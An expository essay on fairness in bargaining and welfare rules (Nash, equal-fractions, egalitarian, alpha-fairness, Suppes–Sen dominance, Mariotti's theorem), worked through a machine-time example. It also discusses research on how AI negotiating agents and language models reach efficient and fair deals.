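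With three or more agents, no scale-invariant rule can guarantee each agent at least the smaller of their gains under the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. For example, suppose three people can divide their time between two projects. The first gives 5 to A only, and the second gives 1 to B and 10 to C. If the first project gets a share *p* of the time, the product of the gains is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)², so the Nash rule sets *p* at 1/3 and B gains 2/3. The utilitarian rule spends all the time on the second project, which gives B 1. The egalitarian rule gives everyone 5/6. B therefore gains less under the Nash rule than under either of the two rules it is meant to reconcile.

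### When A can use only 30 hours

Suppose A can use at most 30 hours on the machine, while B and C can still use all 60. The split 20-20-20 remains possible, so the Nash rule still picks it. The equal-fractions rule does not, because A's ideal gain has fallen from 360 to 180. To get a fraction *t* of its ideal gain, A needs 30*t* hours, and B and C need 60*t* each. The total, 150*t*, must equal 60, so *t* is 0.4 and the hours are 12-24-24. The 30-hour limit reduces A's share by 8 hours, even though A was getting only 20 hours before.

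Nash defended independence by imagining two people who agree that some bargain would be fair if they could choose from a large set. They should then be willing to promise not to pursue certain other bargains, as long as the fair one stays available. Having fewer options gives them no reason to change their minds.

The equal-fractions rule also gives A a reason to hide its limit. If A can convince the others that it could use 60 hours, it gets 20 hours instead of 12. Under the Nash rule, this lie gains A nothing.

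*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) asks whether an arbitrator who first evaluates the alternatives and then picks the best could be using the Nash rule or the equal-fractions rule. With a fixed disagreement point, the arbitrator could be using the Nash rule, since the product of gains ranks all the outcomes. The equal-fractions rule cannot come from any fixed ranking, because it picks 20-20-20 without the limit and 12-24-24 with it, even though both outcomes are possible in either case.

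The defender of equal fractions can reply that fairness should depend on how fully each person's wants are met. Under 20-20-20, A gets two thirds of the hours it could use, while B and C each get only a third. If 30, 60 and 60 were the hours of treatment that three patients needed, meeting 40% of each patient's need would seem at least as fair as giving everyone 20 hours.

But being able to use more hours does not always give someone a claim to them. If A runs a small business and B a large one, it is not obvious that B should get twice as much time. The limit also leaves the value of A's first 30 hours unchanged. Unless capacity reflects need or some other claim, independence seems the better guide in this case.

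The Nash rule looks worse in a different example. Suppose A and B can gain 75 each, or either can gain 100 while the other gains nothing, and they can draw lots among these agreements. The Nash rule gives both 75. Then a new agreement becomes available under which A gains 100 and B gains 70. The product of these gains is 7,000, compared with 5,625 before, so the Nash rule switches to the new agreement and B's gain falls by 5. Both ideal gains are still 100, so the Nash rule violates even restricted monotonicity. The equal-fractions rule would choose a lottery that includes the new agreement and gives each agent an expected gain of about 77.

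A supporter of the Nash rule can say that B loses 7% while A gains 33%. But B has good reason to object, because the group now has better options and could have made both agents better off than before.

Kalai and Smorodinsky chose monotonicity over independence for two-agent problems. No rule can satisfy both along with Nash's other requirements, but this conflict depends on scale invariance. The egalitarian rule chooses 10-20-30 with or without the limit on A's hours, and it gives both agents about 77 in the second example. An arbitrator who can compare utilities can therefore keep both conditions. With three or more agents, however, the egalitarian rule may forgo gains that some agent could have had.

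Agents who cannot compare utilities or communicate also need to settle on the same rule. Treutlein compares the two scale-invariant rules for this purpose and concludes that the Nash rule may be a good Schelling point, a choice that people can expect each other to make without discussing it.

### One scale from the sum to the minimum

The utilitarian, Nash and leximin rules belong to a single family, known as alpha-fairness. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, trace it to the economist Anthony Atkinson, who in 1970 adapted earlier measures of people's aversion to risk to measure aversion to inequality. If *g*ᵢ is the gain of agent *i*, the rule maximises

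*W* = Σ *g*ᵢ^(1 − α)/(1 − α)

for some α of at least 0. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, and the sum of the logarithms of the gains takes its place.

At α = 0, *W* is the sum of the gains, so the rule is utilitarian. At α = 1, it is the Nash rule, since the sum of the logarithms of the gains is largest when their product is largest. Values above 1 give the prioritarian rules that Moulin describes, which approach leximin as α grows. With α = 2, for example, the rule minimises the sum of 1/*g*.

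The parameter α determines how much more a small benefit counts when it goes to someone who gains less. If A gains twice as much as B, a small benefit to B counts 2^α times as much as the same benefit to A. The two benefits count equally when α is 0, while B's counts twice as much when α is 1 and four times as much when α is 2.

In the machine example, each agent's hours are proportional to *v*^((1 − α)/α), where *v* is the value of an hour to that agent and α is above 0. With α = 2, the hours are proportional to 1/√*v*, so A gets about 14.5 hours, B 20.5 and C 25.

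| α | Gains of A, B and C | Total gain | Share of the largest total given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 360, 0, 0 | 360 | 0% |
| 1/2 | 196, 49, 22 | 267 | 26% |
| 1 (Nash) | 120, 60, 40 | 220 | 39% |
| 2 | 87, 61, 50 | 198 | 45% |
| Approaching infinity (leximin) | 60, 60, 60 | 180 | 50% |

The exponent (1 − α)/α is zero only when α is 1, so the Nash rule is the only member of the family that divides the hours without using the values 6, 3 and 2. Anyone who uses another α has to defend both the common scale and the choice of α.

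### The price of fairness

The last column of the table shows what Bertsimas and colleagues call the price of fairness. It is the difference between the largest possible total and the total under the fair rule, divided by the largest total. For the Nash rule it is (360 − 220)/360, or about 39%.

Bertsimas and colleagues calculated limits on the share of the maximum total welfare that each rule can lose when all *n* agents have the same ideal gain and can use lotteries. The loss is at most 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* for the Nash rule and 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² for leximin. With two agents, these limits are 8.6% and 11.1%. With five, they are 30.6% and 44.4%, and both approach 100% as the number of agents grows. In the machine example, the loss under the Nash rule exceeds the three-agent limit of 17.9% because the agents' ideal gains are unequal.

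One of their examples shows why fairness can reduce the total by a larger percentage in a larger group. With four users, the example has two cables laid end to end, each of which can carry one unit of data. Two users need one cable each, a different one for each user, and the other two need both cables. The largest total is 2, reached when the users who need one cable get all the capacity. The Nash rule gives each of them 1/2 and each of the others 1/4, for a total of 1.5. This is 25% below the largest total, exactly the limit for the Nash rule with four agents. Leximin gives everyone 1/3, which puts the total about 33% below the largest. Its total is lower because it gives more to the users who need both cables, and each unit they receive uses capacity that could have carried one unit for each of two other users.

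These limits depend on whether lotteries are allowed. Suppose two agents can give a prize worth 1 to either of them, or split it and get only 0.01 each. Without lotteries, both fair rules choose the split, which loses 98% of the maximum total gain. Tossing a coin for the whole prize gives each agent an expected gain of 1/2, with no loss in the expected total.

Like any total, the price of fairness depends on a common scale. If we measure the agents' utilities so that an hour is worth 1 to everyone, the same 20-20-20 division of the machine has a price of zero. The price changes with the scale even when the rule is scale-invariant, so an arbitrator who cannot compare the agents' utilities cannot interpret the figure of 39%.

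The name also suggests that the largest total is the normal outcome and fairness a departure from it. An egalitarian could just as well calculate the price of efficiency, which Bertsimas and colleagues measure in their 2012 paper by how far the smallest gain falls below its largest possible value. In the machine example, that value is 60. The utilitarian rule reduces it by 100%, the Nash rule by 33% and the rule with α = 2 by 16%. Moving from Nash to α = 2 raises C's gain from 40 to 50 and lowers the total by another 6% of its maximum, which many people would consider a good trade.

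The plan with the largest total benefit may not be available in practice. Delays added about 10 billion dollars to US passenger airlines' direct operating costs in the year to September 2008. Researchers had proposed many ways to schedule flights that would reduce the total cost, but the authorities had adopted very few of them. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute this to concerns about fairness, because some airlines would have done worse than under the existing system. If the losers can block the plan with the largest total, it makes more sense to compare a fair plan with the status quo than with that plan.

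### The rules side by side

The table compares the main rules. "Weakly" means the rule is only weakly efficient. The last column gives the hours if A can use at most 30.

| Rule | Efficient with three or more agents | Scale invariant | Independent of irrelevant alternatives | New options never hurt anyone | Hours (A-B-C) | Hours with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | yes | no | yes | no | 60-0-0 | 30-30-0 |
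| Relative utilitarian | yes | yes | no | no | any full split | 30 for A, the rest either way |
| Nash | yes | yes | yes | no | 20-20-20 | 20-20-20 |
| Equal-fractions | weakly | yes | no | only if ideal gains stay the same | 20-20-20 | 12-24-24 |
| Egalitarian | weakly | no | yes | yes | 10-20-30 | 10-20-30 |
| Leximin | yes | no | yes | no | 10-20-30 | 10-20-30 |

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* notes that people do not usually count the utilitarian rule as a bargaining solution, because it can leave an agent worse off than it would be without a deal.

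The limit has opposite effects under the two rules that use ideal gains. Under equal fractions, A gets fewer hours because it now needs fewer to reach the same fraction of its ideal gain. Under relative utilitarianism, A is guaranteed all the hours it can use because each hour now provides a larger fraction of A's ideal gain than of B's or C's. Both results have some logic, which is a reason to doubt arguments that rely on ideal gains alone.

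The conditions are not equally important, so counting each rule's "yes" entries would not settle which rule is best. If nobody can compare the agents' utilities, scale invariance is essential, and the Nash rule has the strongest record in the table. If somebody can compare them, scale invariance is a defect, and the choice is mainly between members of the alpha family. That choice depends on how much total benefit one would give up to help the agent who gains least.

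### When the parties follow different rules

People who accept different fair rules may fail to reach any agreement. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) give an example in which two agents each choose between two plans. If both choose the first plan, they get (4, 1), and if both choose the second, they get (2, 2). If they choose different plans, both get nothing.

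The first plan has the larger total gain, 5 instead of 4, while the second has the larger minimum gain, 2 instead of 1. The Nash rule selects a coin toss between them, for expected gains of 3 and 1.5. If the first agent follows the utilitarian rule and the second follows leximin, they choose different plans and get (0, 0), the worst outcome under all of these rules.

Nobody could defend choosing (1, 11) over (15, 10) on impartial grounds, because swapping the agents' positions turns (1, 11) into (11, 1), which is worse for both agents than (15, 10). Swapping positions does not settle the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), so the agents can sincerely disagree about which is fair.

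Stastny and colleagues were concerned that companies might separately train AI systems to negotiate for them without first agreeing on a rule. They tested this with small learning programs in four repeated games. Two had one obvious way to cooperate, and two were bargaining problems. The first bargaining problem was based on the plans above. In the second, two players moved around a grid collecting coins. They earned the most in total by always collecting certain coins together, but this benefited one player more. A fairer arrangement let the player who gained less sometimes take a coin alone.

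Some of the programs learned to maximise either the total payoff or a measure that penalised inequality, and to punish a partner who stopped cooperating. Others had no explicit rule but learned to anticipate how their partner would learn. The researchers then paired programs that had not trained together. In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, they usually still cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same rule and much worse if they had learned different ones. In the coin game, a program sometimes treated its partner's use of a different fairness standard as cheating and punished the partner.

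The researchers also built programs that accepted more than one rule. If the partner seemed to be following a different rule, the program picked again at random from the rules it accepted, and it punished only real defections. These programs did much better, and coordination failed only if the two partners accepted no rule in common.

But a partner could exploit a program that accepted both rules by accepting only the inequality-averse one, which the program would then follow. With the two plans, a flexible first agent would get 2 instead of 4. Each side therefore has a reason to appear stubborn, but if both are stubborn, they get nothing.

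This was early work with two players, simple games and full knowledge of each other's payoffs, so it is weak evidence of how often more capable systems would fail. It does show that training each agent to cooperate is not enough. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) offers a richer test for language models, using a version of the board game Diplomacy that rewards players for disarming. The paper constructs a case in which everyone can disarm, but two players border the same neutral province and only one can have it. Either allocation is an efficient equilibrium, but the two players prefer different ones. Able negotiators should settle on one of them instead of fighting.

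### How to resist an unfair offer

An agent who accepts any deal that is better than nothing invites others to claim that a lopsided deal is fair, but one who rejects every deal it considers unfair will lose many deals because of honest disagreements about what is fair. As a middle course, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, proposed in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* that an agent should accept an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than it would under the deal the agent considers fair.

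In one example, two agents get 8 each if they don't cooperate. You think (12, 12) is fair, where the first number is your payoff, and the other agent thinks (11, 13) is. If you give in, others learn that they can get more from you by changing their idea of fairness. But you can safely settle for (10, 11), because the other agent gets less than the 12 you consider fair for it and so gains nothing by asking for 13. The other agent can safely accept too, because you get less than the 11 it considers fair for you.

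Another version uses chance. In an example from Shlomi, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, you consider 10 dollars each fair, but the other side offers a deal that gives them 15 and you 4. You would accept with a probability just below 2/3, so that they expect slightly less than 10. With the plans worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), the second agent could accept the first plan slightly less than half the time, so that the first agent expects slightly less than the 2 it would get from (2, 2).

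This method needs no interpersonal comparison of utility. You compare what the other agent expects from its offer with what the same agent would get from a fair deal, so the units of its utility do not matter. But you have to know its preferences, and it may lie about them.

Refusal must also be final. If the other agent can repeat the offer until you happen to accept, or make the same offer to your neighbour, it loses very little when you refuse. Yudkowsky notes that the deterrent has to allow for whatever else the other side can do.

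The drawback is that some good deals fail. In the dollar example, both sides get nothing at least a third of the time, and your expected gain is about 2.67 dollars instead of the 4 you could have had. That may be worthwhile if you will face many such offers and others can learn how you respond. In a single negotiation with someone who sincerely disagrees and will not change their mind, it leaves both sides worse off.

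In the discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, another participant suggested a less wasteful method, giving each agent what the other considers that agent's fair share. In the first example, you would get 11 and the other agent 12, which is better for both than (10, 11). But an agent's own idea of fairness then affects only the other's payoff. It loses nothing by asking for too much, so even slight spite could lead it to do that. Yudkowsky's method avoids this by making the other side's payoff fall a little with every step away from the fair deal.

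Even a small penalty can cause a large loss if both agents are biased. *Cooperative Oracles*, which develops the proposal mathematically, describes two agents who could each get 1 by cooperating fully. Each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. If an agent gets less than 1.1, it reduces the 0.8 it will allow the other by a tenth of its own shortfall. They can agree only if both get *x* or less, where *x* = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *x*), or about 0.77. Each therefore gets less than the 0.8 that the other was willing to give it.

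With three agents, the penalty can also fall on an agent that did nothing wrong. Suppose C considers 10-20-30 fair, but A will agree only to 20-20-20. A would gain 60 under C's proposal and 120 under its own, so C accepts A's proposal just under half the time, which keeps A's expected gain to no more than 60. B would gain 60 under either proposal, but its expected gain falls to about 30.

The method also protects only agents whose refusal matters. A commenter on *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* considers a case in which Alice alone decides the outcome and Bob cannot punish her. If Alice should still treat Bob fairly, the reason cannot be that he might refuse.

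## Why an efficient outcome can still be unfair

Someone who cannot refuse an outcome can still complain that it is unfair. But there is a simple argument that nobody can justifiably complain about an efficient outcome. It has two premises:

1. An agent has a complaint only if some other feasible outcome would be better for it and worse for nobody.
2. If an outcome is efficient, no such alternative exists.

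Open Oregon's *8.3 Utility and Pareto Optimality*, a textbook chapter on the orthodox economic view of welfare, comes close to this argument. It concludes that once a society knows it has reached the position of maximum benefit, "no justification can be made to either harm or benefit anyone". The argument's second premise only restates the definition of efficiency, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the first.

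### When C gets all the hours

Suppose C gets all 60 hours on the machine. C gains 120, and A and B gain nothing. This is efficient, like every split that uses all the hours. But if C gave A 20 hours, A would gain 120 and C would lose only 40. Giving C all the hours produces a smaller total gain than any other split that uses them all, so even a utilitarian with no concern for equality would object. Yet the first premise implies that A and B have nothing to complain about.

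The premise has the odd consequence that C can remove A's complaint by taking more. Suppose C uses the machine for 59 hours and it stands idle for one. A has a complaint, because A could use the idle hour at nobody's expense. If C then takes that hour too, the split becomes efficient and the complaint disappears, but giving C more hardly answers A, who still has nothing.

The argument also gives C no right to keep the hours. The split 20-20-20 is efficient too, so C could not object on efficiency grounds if an arbitrator imposed it instead. To conclude that nobody should disturb an efficient outcome, one must also assume that whoever has the hours now is entitled to them.

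Economists generally accept that efficiency does not guarantee fairness. Endriss's *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2010) points out that giving everything to one agent is efficient whenever that agent always prefers more, so efficient solutions "need not be fair at all". Crooked Timber's *The most misleading definition in economics* (2015) objects to the term "Pareto optimal" because it can apply both to a highly equal distribution and to one in which a single person has all the wealth and everyone else barely survives.

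CORE Econ's *Unit 5 The rules of the game* treats efficiency and fairness as separate questions. In its example, An picks up a 100-dollar bill in the street and offers her friend Bai one cent. If both care only about their own money, this division is as efficient as an equal split. Most people would think it unfair. They might change their minds if they learned that An had just lost her job and her home while Bai was well off, but the division would be equally efficient either way.

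People can reject the first premise without accepting waste. Some people do prefer an inefficient equal split to an efficient unequal one, but A and B can object to 0-0-60 and still insist that the machine always be in use.

### What a complaint can appeal to

A better premise would compare the burden of meeting a complaint with the burden of ignoring it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a moral theory of this kind, in which an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that a burden on one person is not enough to make rejection reasonable. A reasonable person withdraws the objection if every alternative would place a greater burden on somebody else. But if some alternative would leave everyone with a smaller burden than the objector's, the objection stands, even though meeting it would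 still burden someone.

Scanlon's theory assesses general principles rather than single decisions, but the same comparison can be applied to the machine. A loses 120 if the arbitrator chooses 0-0-60 over 20-20-20, while C loses 80 if the arbitrator chooses the equal split, so A has a stronger objection than C. B's case is less clear. If the burden is measured by the size of the loss, C's objection outweighs B's, because B loses 60. If it is measured by how little someone ends up with, B's objection is stronger, because B gets nothing under 0-0-60 while C still gains 40 under 20-20-20. Under Scanlon's theory, A and B cannot combine their losses into a stronger objection.

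Measuring the size of an agent's complaint requires a benchmark. The least demanding one is the agent's fallback, its utility at the disagreement point. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, attributes a roughly similar test to the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who requires that everyone have sufficient reason to prefer a moral rule to having no rule at all. Under this test, other people's reasons count for someone only if he or she happens to care about them or is affected by what they do. Scanlon objects that one person who thinks the needy are undeserving could then block any duty to help them.

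Comparing a bargain with the no-deal fallback rules out very little, since all three agents do better under a 1-1-58 split than with no deal. Scanlon's own approach rules out more, but he admits that it can demand a lot from people in a good position. He adds that judging how demanding a principle is also means considering those who would go without if nobody had to make the sacrifice.

An outcome can also be compared with one in which everyone gains equally. In the machine example, everyone could gain 60, so A and B each fall 60 short under 0-0-60. Under 20-20-20, C falls 20 short. This comparison requires measuring everyone's gains on a common scale.

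An outcome is envy-free if no agent would rather have another agent's share than its own. If C has 60 hours and A and B have none, A and B both envy C. We can test for envy without a common scale of utility, because each agent judges all the shares by its own preferences. But as Endriss notes, envy can't be defined without saying which goods each agent holds, so a list of utilities is not enough to test for it.

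No efficient split here satisfies both benchmarks. The only envy-free way to use all 60 hours is 20-20-20, because under any unequal split someone would prefer another agent's larger share. But 20-20-20 leaves C's gain below 60. The 10-20-30 split equalizes gains, but A would rather have C's hours. A complaint based on one benchmark therefore has to be weighed against complaints based on the other.

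### "It maximises welfare under some weights"

When the feasible set is convex, every efficient outcome maximises total welfare under some weighting of the agents' utilities. The set is convex if it contains every mixture of the outcomes in it, as it does when the agents can use lotteries. So the fact that 0-0-60 maximises total welfare when C's utility gets enough weight is not a reason to prefer it to other efficient outcomes.

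To see why, take an efficient outcome and consider all the combinations of gains that would be better for everyone. None of them is feasible. These combinations also form a convex set, so a flat surface can separate them from the feasible set, passing through the chosen outcome. With two agents, the surface is a straight line. With three, its equation is

*w*_A · *g*_A + *w*_B · *g*_B + *w*_C · *g*_C = *k*,

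where the *g*'s are the agents' gains and *k* is a constant. Every feasible outcome lies on the surface or below it, so none has a larger weighted sum than the chosen outcome. No weight can be negative, because the better combinations include arbitrarily large gains for each agent and all of them must lie on the upper side.

In the machine example, the weights 1, 2 and 3 support every full split equally, including 0-0-60. The weights 1, 1 and 4 support only 0-0-60, as do the weights 0, 0 and 1, which make C a dictator because only C's utility counts.

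An outcome is therefore not justified just because some set of weights favours it. Someone who relies on the weights 1, 1 and 4 has to explain why C's utility should count four times as much as A's. It would be a good reason if C spoke for four people, but it is not enough that these weights favour 0-0-60.

If some agents have a weight of zero, maximizing the weighted sum may not even produce an efficient outcome. Suppose C can use at most 10 of the machine's 60 hours. With weights of 0, 0 and 1 for A, B and C, any split that gives C 10 hours maximizes the sum, including one that leaves the machine idle for the other 50. Positive weights for everyone rule this out, because giving an idle hour to someone who can use it would then increase the sum.

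But some efficient outcomes do not maximize any weighted sum of gains in which every weight is positive. Suppose the gains of A, B and C are 6, 3 and 2 times the square root of their hours. Giving all 60 hours to C is efficient, but it maximizes a weighted sum only if A and B have zero weight. The first few seconds add so much per second to A's gain that any positive weight on A would give A some time, and the same is true of B.

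*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact condition for efficiency in the convex case. An outcome is efficient if and only if it survives a series of rounds, each keeping only the remaining outcomes with the largest weighted sum. Weights may be zero in the earlier rounds, but everyone's weight must be positive in the last. For example, when C can use only 10 hours, the first round might give weight only to C and the second might weight everyone equally, which leads to 50-0-10. An outcome can therefore be efficient even if some agents' interests are used only to break ties.

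Without lotteries, an efficient outcome need not maximise any weighted sum. If the only possible gains for two agents are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), then (1, 1) is efficient, but one of the other two has a larger sum whatever the weights. (Weaker conditions that rule out only small improvements also lead to weights, this time on the agents' gradients.)

### Exchanging the agents' positions

An arbitrator can reject some efficient outcomes without choosing weights or deciding how much equality matters. Suppose A, B and C get 10, 30 and 20 hours, and gain 60, 90 and 40. This split is efficient because it uses all the hours. If A and B exchanged gains, A would need 15 hours to gain 90, B would need 20 to gain 60, and C would still need 20 to gain 40. That totals 55 hours, leaving 5 to share.

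If the agents share those 5 hours equally, the largest gain rises from 90 to 100, the middle one from 60 to 65, and the smallest from 40 to about 43. B does worse, but the only argument for the original split is that it gives B in particular the best position.

Under Suppes–Sen dominance, named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen, one outcome dominates another if it is better for everyone after the agents' positions are exchanged in some way. Listing the gains in each outcome from smallest to largest and comparing the lists place by place shows whether this holds.

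The test is about as weak as a test of fairness between agents can be. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three agents would prefer the dominating outcome whatever their attitude to risk. That outcome also ranks higher on the sum of the gains, their product and the smallest gain. Sen saw the principle as what utilitarianism and maximin have in common.

If A, B and C gain 6, 3 and 2 units per hour on a common scale, a split that uses all the hours passes the test exactly when A gains at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C. If B gained more than A, swapping their gains would save time, because B needs twice as long as A for each unit of gain. The table compares five splits.

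| Hours (A-B-C) | Gains | Who gains less than 60 | Who would rather have another's hours | Suppes–Sen test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-0-60 | 0, 0, 120 | A, B | A, B | fails |
| 10-30-20 | 60, 90, 40 | C | A, C | fails |
| 60-0-0 | 360, 0, 0 | B, C | B, C | passes |
| 20-20-20 | 120, 60, 40 | C | nobody | passes |
| 10-20-30 | 60, 60, 60 | nobody | A, B | passes |

C's dictatorship fails the test because A could gain 120 in 20 hours, which would leave 40 hours to share. A's dictatorship passes, even though B and C get nothing from it. Failing the test is strong evidence that an outcome is unfair, but passing is only weak evidence that it is fair.

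The outcome (1, 11), from the example of Stastny and colleagues, also fails the test. It is efficient, but no impartial welfare function prefers it to (15, 10). Such a function ranks (1, 11) and (11, 1) equally, and (15, 10) is better for both agents than (11, 1).

Mariotti considers the objection that (11, 1) should not affect the agents' choice because it is not among their options, and proposes a narrower test. This test rejects an outcome only if the version with the positions exchanged is feasible and some other feasible outcome is better for everyone. The split 10-30-20 still fails, because gains of 90, 60 and 40 are feasible. The outcome (1, 11) also fails if the agents can throw away part of what they get.

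### What the test compares

To apply the test, an arbitrator must be able to judge whether A's gain under one outcome is larger than B's gain under another. The arbitrator doesn't need to know how much larger, so the comparison is only ordinal, as with leximin. Mariotti applies the test to gains over the disagreement point rather than to the agents' overall welfare, so how well off the agents were beforehand doesn't count.

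Suppes's original version, published in 1966 for two people, did not compare their utilities. Sen showed that it could conflict with efficiency and amended it by requiring that anyone who imagines being in another person's position also adopt that person's preferences.

### Mariotti's theorem

A scale-invariant rule chooses an outcome without comparing the agents' utilities, so the outcome could easily fail a test that compares them. Mariotti proved that the Nash rule is the only scale-invariant rule whose outcome never fails such a test.

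The Nash rule passes this test. It chooses the outcome with the largest product of the agents' gains, and exchanging the agents' positions does not change that product. If an outcome were better for everyone after an exchange, its product would be larger than the Nash outcome's, which is impossible.

To see why other scale-invariant rules fail, suppose A and B share 60 hours, each worth 1 to either of them. The Nash rule gives each of them 30 hours, while another rule gives A 48 and B 12. The arbitrator then learns that an hour is worth 2 to B. Because the second rule is scale invariant, it still gives A 48 hours and B 12, so their gains are 48 and 24. An equal split would give A a gain of 30 and B a gain of 60. If those two gains were swapped, A would gain 60 and B 30, which is better for both than 48 and 24.

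The same method works for any two-agent problem. Let *s* be the outcome that the other rule picks, with positive gains *s*_A and *s*_B, and let *n* be the Nash outcome. The product of the gains is larger at *n*, so we can shrink both of its gains by the same percentage until the product equals *s*_A · *s*_B. Call the result *t*. We now multiply A's utilities by λ_A and B's by λ_B so that *t* becomes *s* with the positions exchanged:

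λ_A · *t*_A = λ_B · *s*_B and λ_B · *t*_B = λ_A · *s*_A.

One equation sets the ratio λ_A/λ_B to *s*_B/*t*_A, and the other sets it to *t*_B/*s*_A. These values are equal because *t* and *s* have the same product, so both equations can hold at once. In the new units, *t* is therefore *s* with the positions exchanged. The Nash outcome is better than *t* for both agents, so it is better than this exchanged version of *s*. Scale invariance requires the rule to keep choosing *s* in the new units, so *s* fails the test. A similar argument covers outcomes in which someone gains nothing, and Mariotti extends the proof to any number of agents.

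The equal-fractions rule does not pass, even though it too is efficient for two agents, impartial and scale invariant. Mariotti gives a counterexample. With his numbers multiplied by 8, A and B can reach gains of (0, 8), (5, 8) and (9, 0), as well as mixtures of these and anything worse. Their ideal gains are 9 and 8. The equal-fractions rule gives each of them 9/13 of its ideal gain, or about 6.23 for A and 5.54 for B. But (5.8, 6.4) is also feasible, and exchanging the positions turns it into (6.4, 5.8), which is better for both than the rule's outcome. The rule favours A because A's ideal gain is larger, although B loses two units for each extra unit A gains in this range.

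The theorem does not use independence of irrelevant alternatives, the hardest of Nash's axioms to defend as a principle of fairness. However, Mariotti shows that when the agents can throw away part of their gains, any rule that is weakly efficient, symmetric and independent passes the test. Suppose such a rule picked *s*, and some feasible outcome were better for both agents than *s* with the positions exchanged. The exchanged version would then be feasible too. If we remove everything except *s*, its exchanged version, the disagreement point and their mixtures, the rule must still choose *s* by independence. By symmetry, *s* must then give both agents equal gains, so exchanging the positions changes nothing. Some feasible outcome is therefore better for both agents than *s* itself, which contradicts weak efficiency.

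The Nash rule also passes a more demanding test. Suppose two agents can have (9, 3) or (7, 7). Neither outcome dominates the other in the Suppes–Sen sense, because (9, 3) has the higher larger gain and (7, 7) has the higher smaller gain. Evening out (9, 3) produces only (6, 6), which is worse for both agents than (7, 7), so the more demanding test rejects (9, 3). No Nash outcome can fail this test, since evening out the gains never lowers their product. The test depends on the size of the differences between agents' gains, so an arbitrator who starts from ordinal comparisons ends up meeting a stronger standard.

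Mariotti's result is probably the best argument for calling the Nash rule fair when nobody knows how the agents' utilities compare. The result also holds when the agents have only a finite list of options and no lotteries. But Mariotti limits the fairness reading to cases where the disagreement point is relevant to fairness and the arbitrator can decide from utilities alone. The argument is also much weaker once the arbitrator knows how the utilities compare. If the numbers 6, 3 and 2 are correct, the utilitarian and egalitarian splits also pass the test.

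Even an arbitrator who doesn't know the scale might tolerate a rule that sometimes fails slightly. In Mariotti's counterexample, the alternative improves the better position by about 3% and the worse one by about 5%. Someone with an independent reason to favour equal fractions could accept a failure that small.

### Efficient and fair deals between language models

How often efficient deals are also fair is partly an empirical question. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied it using AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiation tasks for language models. They tested five models, each playing both sides. The models bought and sold goods online, ordered food, arranged taxi rides and rented apartments. Some tasks had one buyer and one seller, while others had several of each.

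The buyer and seller negotiated a price along with terms such as delivery time, return policy or length of lease. Each knew only how much it valued these terms itself. They had up to 20 rounds to propose identical contracts, and a deal was valid only if it left neither side worse off. A higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller without changing their total gain. Other terms can increase the total, for example if fast delivery is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.

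Liu and colleagues divided each side's gain by the largest total gain available, giving *r*_b for the buyer and *r*_s for the seller. A deal is fully efficient if it falls on the line *r*_b + *r*_s = 1. The researchers counted a deal as fair and efficient if it was within 0.05 of that line and *r*_b · *r*_s was at least 0.20. An equal split of the whole gain gives the maximum product, 0.25. The threshold is not a strict standard of equality, since it allows either side to take up to about 72% of the gain in a fully efficient deal.

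The models nearly always reached a deal, running out of time in at most 8.2% of tasks, but no more than 8.9% of any model's deals were both fair and efficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest share of nearly efficient deals, at 21.2%, but only 8.5% of its deals were both nearly efficient and fair. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5% and 8.1%. About 60% of Claude's nearly efficient deals and 44% of GPT-5.4's were therefore too lopsided to count as fair.

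The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, captured 54% of the available gain on average, counting failed negotiations as zero. The side that did worse got about 15% of the available gain, and the other side about 39%.

These figures show that models that find efficient deals more often do not necessarily find fair ones more often. They are weaker evidence that the lopsided deals were unfair. Gains are measured only in money, so the definition of fairness assumes that a dollar matters equally to both sides. Most of the tasks also involved competition. A seller with several eager buyers can expect a larger share than a seller with one, and the division of the gain alone does not determine whether that advantage is fair.

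## Why a stationary outcome can still be unfair

A negotiation can settle on a lopsided deal, so the fact that nobody moves any further doesn't show that the deal is fair. Researchers call such outcomes stationary, but the word has two meanings. In optimisation, a point is stationary if no small change improves it for everyone. In game theory, an equilibrium is stationary if nobody's strategy depends on what happened in past rounds. An outcome can be stationary in either sense and still leave somebody with little or nothing.

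### When no small change helps everyone

A mediator with many possible agreements usually can't compare them all. Instead, the mediator can start with one and keep making small changes that help every agent until no such change is left.

Suppose the agents must choose a decision *x*, and agent *i* bears a cost ℓᵢ(*x*), which is the negative of its utility. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ(*x*) points in the direction in which this cost rises fastest, and its length measures how steeply it rises. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, define *x* as Pareto-stationary if there are weights β₁, …, βₙ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that

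β₁∇ℓ₁(*x*) + … + βₙ∇ℓₙ(*x*) = 0.

If a small step from *x* reduced every agent's cost at a nonzero rate, it would also reduce the weighted average of the costs, but the equation makes that average flat at *x*. That such weights exist is no reason to accept them, as with the weights that support an efficient outcome. In the machine example, every split that uses all 60 hours is Pareto-stationary, even one that gives C every hour, because moving time from one agent to another never helps all three.

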